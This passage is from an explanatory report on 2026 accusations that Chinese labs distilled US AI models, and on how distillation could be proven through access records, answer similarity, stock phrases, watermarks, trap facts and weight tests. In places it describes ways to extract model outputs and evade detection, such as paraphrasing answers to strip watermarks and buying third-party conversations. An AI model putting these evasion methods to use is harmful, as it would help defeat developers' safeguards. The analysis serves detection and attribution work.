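
The US government soon sided with the companies. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted by CNAS (2026), the White House found that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

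This advisory lists the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied and the skills they wanted, but it doesn't show the records that support the lists. It says that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the period or the list must be wrong. DeepSeek could have used those two models only for later versions of its own. The mistake doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to want the records.

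According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 did sometimes call itself Claude soon after its release, but when K2 gave a wrong name, it was also nearly always Claude. Moonshot allegedly distilled several Claude models too, so K2's answers don't contradict the advisory, but anyone relying on the name alone would have missed the alleged use of GPT-4o.

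That month Anthropic also accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI had counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

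OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is an inference about its purpose. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons".

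China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. It also called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The second point defends distillation in general, so a company could make the same argument even if it had done everything the advisory alleges.

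A lawsuit might have forced both sides to produce records. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Questioning in court can also produce evidence, as it did when Musk made his admission about xAI during a trial about something else. Leaked or published documents could help too. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* describes an investigation from November 2026 that drew on more than 300 documents. Such documents would be most useful if they recorded which answers were used to train which model.

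Access records may also become less complete. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. But developers can buy conversations that other customers have had with Claude or ChatGPT. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct requests. The purchase is deliberate, but the access records contain only what look like ordinary conversations with real users. A lack of suspicious requests is therefore weak evidence that a developer hasn't distilled a model.

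### Similarity of answers

Anyone who can use two models can compare their answers. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee and colleagues gave several models the same questions from three collections, including one of mathematics problems. A judge model then scored how similar each answer was to that of GPT-4o's August 2024 version in style, logical structure and detail, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). As a check, the researchers also measured how many pairs of adjacent words the answers shared.

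| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (1 to 5) | Overlap in word pairs (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Alibaba Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

The judge rated DeepSeek-V3 almost as similar to GPT-4o as another version of GPT-4o was, and much more similar than Claude was. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign of distillation.

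Phi-4 is a good test of that interpretation because it is described as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. It scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3 on the first measure. On word pairs, Phi-4 ranked first, ahead even of the other GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 was close to Llama. The case against DeepSeek therefore looks strong on the first measure but weak on word pairs.

The mathematics scores are even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models have a known teacher, R1 itself. The largest, built on Llama 70B, scored 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, which was not its teacher. That difference is too small to identify a teacher. R1 itself scored 4.68 against o1-preview, about the same as OpenAI's own o1-mini. This similarity need not come from copying, because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and only a few natural ways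 to reach it.

Shared web text also makes models' answers more similar. If two developers train on web crawls full of ChatGPT's answers, both models may learn to open with a short summary, continue with a numbered list and end with an offer of help. Their answers will then resemble ChatGPT's and each other's, even if neither developer queried OpenAI's models.

Public datasets can have an even stronger effect. One of the three question collections was ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A developer that had downloaded ShareGPT might have trained its model on ChatGPT's answers to some of the test questions. The model would then do very well on this part of the test, even though its developer had collected nothing directly from OpenAI.

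To check that the score responds to distillation, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data and tested it after each of three passes. On one collection, its similarity score rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. The score therefore responds to training on a teacher's answers, at least when the model has already seen the test questions. But it would respond in the same way if the answers had come from web pages. A fairer test of a suspected model would use new questions and compare it with other models of the same age, trained on similar crawls. Only similarity beyond the level those models show would need a special explanation.

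### "A testament to the"

Style would be better evidence of distillation if models learned it mainly in post-training, when developers choose the examples. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. In the study, models continued 500 English texts from the first 500 words of each. In their continuations, "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words, but it never appeared in the corpus of human writing from which the openings came. The phrase was common in post-trained models from different companies and rare or absent in base models.

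Only two of the models were base models. The training text of one, OpenAI's davinci-002, ended in June 2021, so it could not have learned the phrase from ChatGPT's answers on the web. The other, Llama 3.1 405B, is much more informative because its training text ran to December 2023 and the study also included a post-trained version with the same pretraining. If web text alone had given models this habit, the base version should have had it too. The difference suggests that the habit came from post-training, as Šekrst's results for OLMo 2 did for phrases such as "as an AI language model".

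But the two versions of Llama received different prompts. The post-trained one had instructions to write at least 5,000 words in the same style, while the base model received only the opening of the text. A base model that continues a newspaper article imitates a journalist, so it may not use "a testament to the" even if it has learned from the web that chatbots often write it. Giving the base model the assistant role and asking for an essay would be a better test.

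Milička and colleagues suggest that such phrases spread from model to model through synthetic data. This is plausible, but so many companies' models use the phrase that it is weak evidence of which model was trained on another's output. A model could have learned it from any of them, or from a public dataset.

### Watermarks that survive training

A company can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, showed that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. When the trained model's weights were public, the researchers could detect this trace with a p-value below 0.00001 even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A signal that strong would appear in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests of models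 that weren't trained on watermarked text.

A simplified version of the method works as follows:

1. Before the teacher model writes each token, its software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely.
2. Another developer trains a student model on the teacher's answers. The student learns some of the teacher's word choices, and with them a slight preference for green tokens.
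3. The teacher's company collects text from the student and uses the key to work out which tokens are green. It counts each combination of preceding words and next token only once, because repeated phrases would distort the result.
4. If *g* of the *n* tokens are green, the company calculates *z* = (2*g* − *n*)/√*n*. A model that has never seen the watermark should choose green tokens about half the time, which makes *z* close to 0.
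5. The company concludes that the student learned from watermarked text only if *z* is above a limit that it set in advance.

With a limit of 4.75, the test wrongly flags about one in a million models that have had no contact with the watermark. How often it misses a real student depends on the strength of the preference and the amount of text. For an invented student that chooses green tokens 52% of the time, the error rates would be:

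| Tokens tested | Green tokens needed | Unexposed models wrongly flagged | Real students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 1 in a million | 77% |
| 20,000 | 10,336 | 1 in a million | 18% |
| 40,000 | 20,476 | 1 in a million | 0.06% |

A false-alarm rate of one in a million applies only to models that were not trained on watermarked text. If ChatGPT put the same watermark in all its answers, the answers that people posted online would contain it too. A model trained on a web crawl could then correctly test positive, because it did learn from ChatGPT's text, but the test would not show whether the model's developer or other people had collected that text from ChatGPT.

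Using a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts would largely solve this. Each group's pattern would be almost absent from the web, so a student that showed it must have learned from that group's answers. The company would then have to test the student against every key, which raises the chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 keys and the same limit, that chance would still be only about 0.1%.

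However, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, found that rewriting the teacher's answers before training could remove the watermark a student would otherwise inherit. Failing to find a watermark is therefore only weak evidence that the student wasn't deliberately distilled. The method also works only if the teacher's company was already watermarking its answers when somebody collected them.

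### Identifying a teacher or a shared ancestor

Without a watermark, a tester can still look for traces of a teacher in the student's writing. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues trained students on the outputs of known teachers, then tried to pick each student's teacher from a list. Shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher. Patterns of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective, a noun and a preposition, worked better, because students tended to adopt the patterns common in their teachers' outputs. These patterns are a finer measure than the overall frequencies of nouns and verbs that *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* compared.

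If the real teacher is not among the candidates, the closest match in such a test will be some other model. If the student learned from a second model that had learned from ChatGPT, the test may correctly find ChatGPT's habits even though the developer did not deliberately distill ChatGPT. The test also can't show whether ChatGPT's answers came from OpenAI's servers or from a web crawl.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, compares the weights of two models instead of their answers. Training starts from random weights, and some trace of these remains afterwards. The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect a model's output, so the researchers can shuffle them to make many equivalent copies of one model. They then compare the original and its copies with the second model. If the two models started from separate random weights, the original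 should be no more similar to the second model than the copies are. With 999 copies, it would be the most similar by chance only once in 1,000 tests. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin.

This test gives excellent evidence that one model is a modified copy of another, but it wasn't designed to detect distillation. If a student model starts from its own random weights and learns only from ChatGPT's answers, the test would classify it as independent of ChatGPT. The test also requires both models' weights, and OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights secret. It is more useful for checking one innocent explanation of a wrong name, which is that a developer built its model on another company's open model and inherited the name with the weights.

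### Planting false facts

Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist so that they could recognise copies of their maps. In *Is OpenAI Using Trap Tokens?*, Breunig wondered whether OpenAI had done something similar by training its models to give certain false answers that no other source would contain. If a rival's model repeated one, OpenAI would know where the answer came from. Breunig had no evidence that OpenAI does this, and OpenAI has not said that it does.

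He also ran R1 on his own computer and asked it why it was called ChatGPT, and R1 explained the name as if it were its own. The question supplied the name, and many web pages explain it. A planted fact would have to be something the question does not reveal and the model could not guess.

Suppose a company plants 20 invented facts, and a model that has never seen them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each. Its chance of guessing three or more would be about one in a million. But if the company gave these false answers to all its users, some would post them online, where a crawler would collect them. A common watermark has the same weakness, and the company could fix it the same way, by giving each fact only to a few accounts it already suspects. If the fact then turned up in a rival's model, and nowhere on the web, the rival almost certainly trained on answers from those accounts.

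No company has announced such a scheme, perhaps because a mistake would give false information to a real customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive to make them less useful for training. The same changes could also help identify the distiller if the company kept a record of them.

### The evidence ranked

The list below ranks kinds of evidence by how well they separate deliberate collection from web contamination. Some kinds low on the list are good evidence of other things.

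| Evidence | How well it separates the two | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The accused developer's training records, or its sworn testimony about a particular model | Very well | Records can be incomplete and testimony vague |
| Planted facts or watermark keys that only suspected accounts received | Very well in principle, but no company is known to have used them this way | Somebody may publish or resell the answers |
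| The accuser's access records, checked by outsiders | Well | The developer may not have trained on the answers |
| The accuser's own summary of its access records | Fairly well | Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts |
| A watermark common to all of a model's answers | Somewhat | Web pages and public datasets contain it too |
| A steady claim to be a rarer assistant | Somewhat | The name or style may come from a public dataset or a third model |
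| Sentence patterns that match one teacher | Weakly | The real teacher may not be among the candidates, or may have taught the model indirectly |
| High overall similarity of answers | Weakly | Shared web text, public datasets and questions with one right answer all raise the score |
| A claim to be ChatGPT | Weakly | Models learn the name from ordinary web text |
| Stock phrases such as "a testament to the" | Hardly at all | Many companies' models use them |
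| A test for shared weights | Not at all | It detects copied weights, and distillation doesn't copy any |
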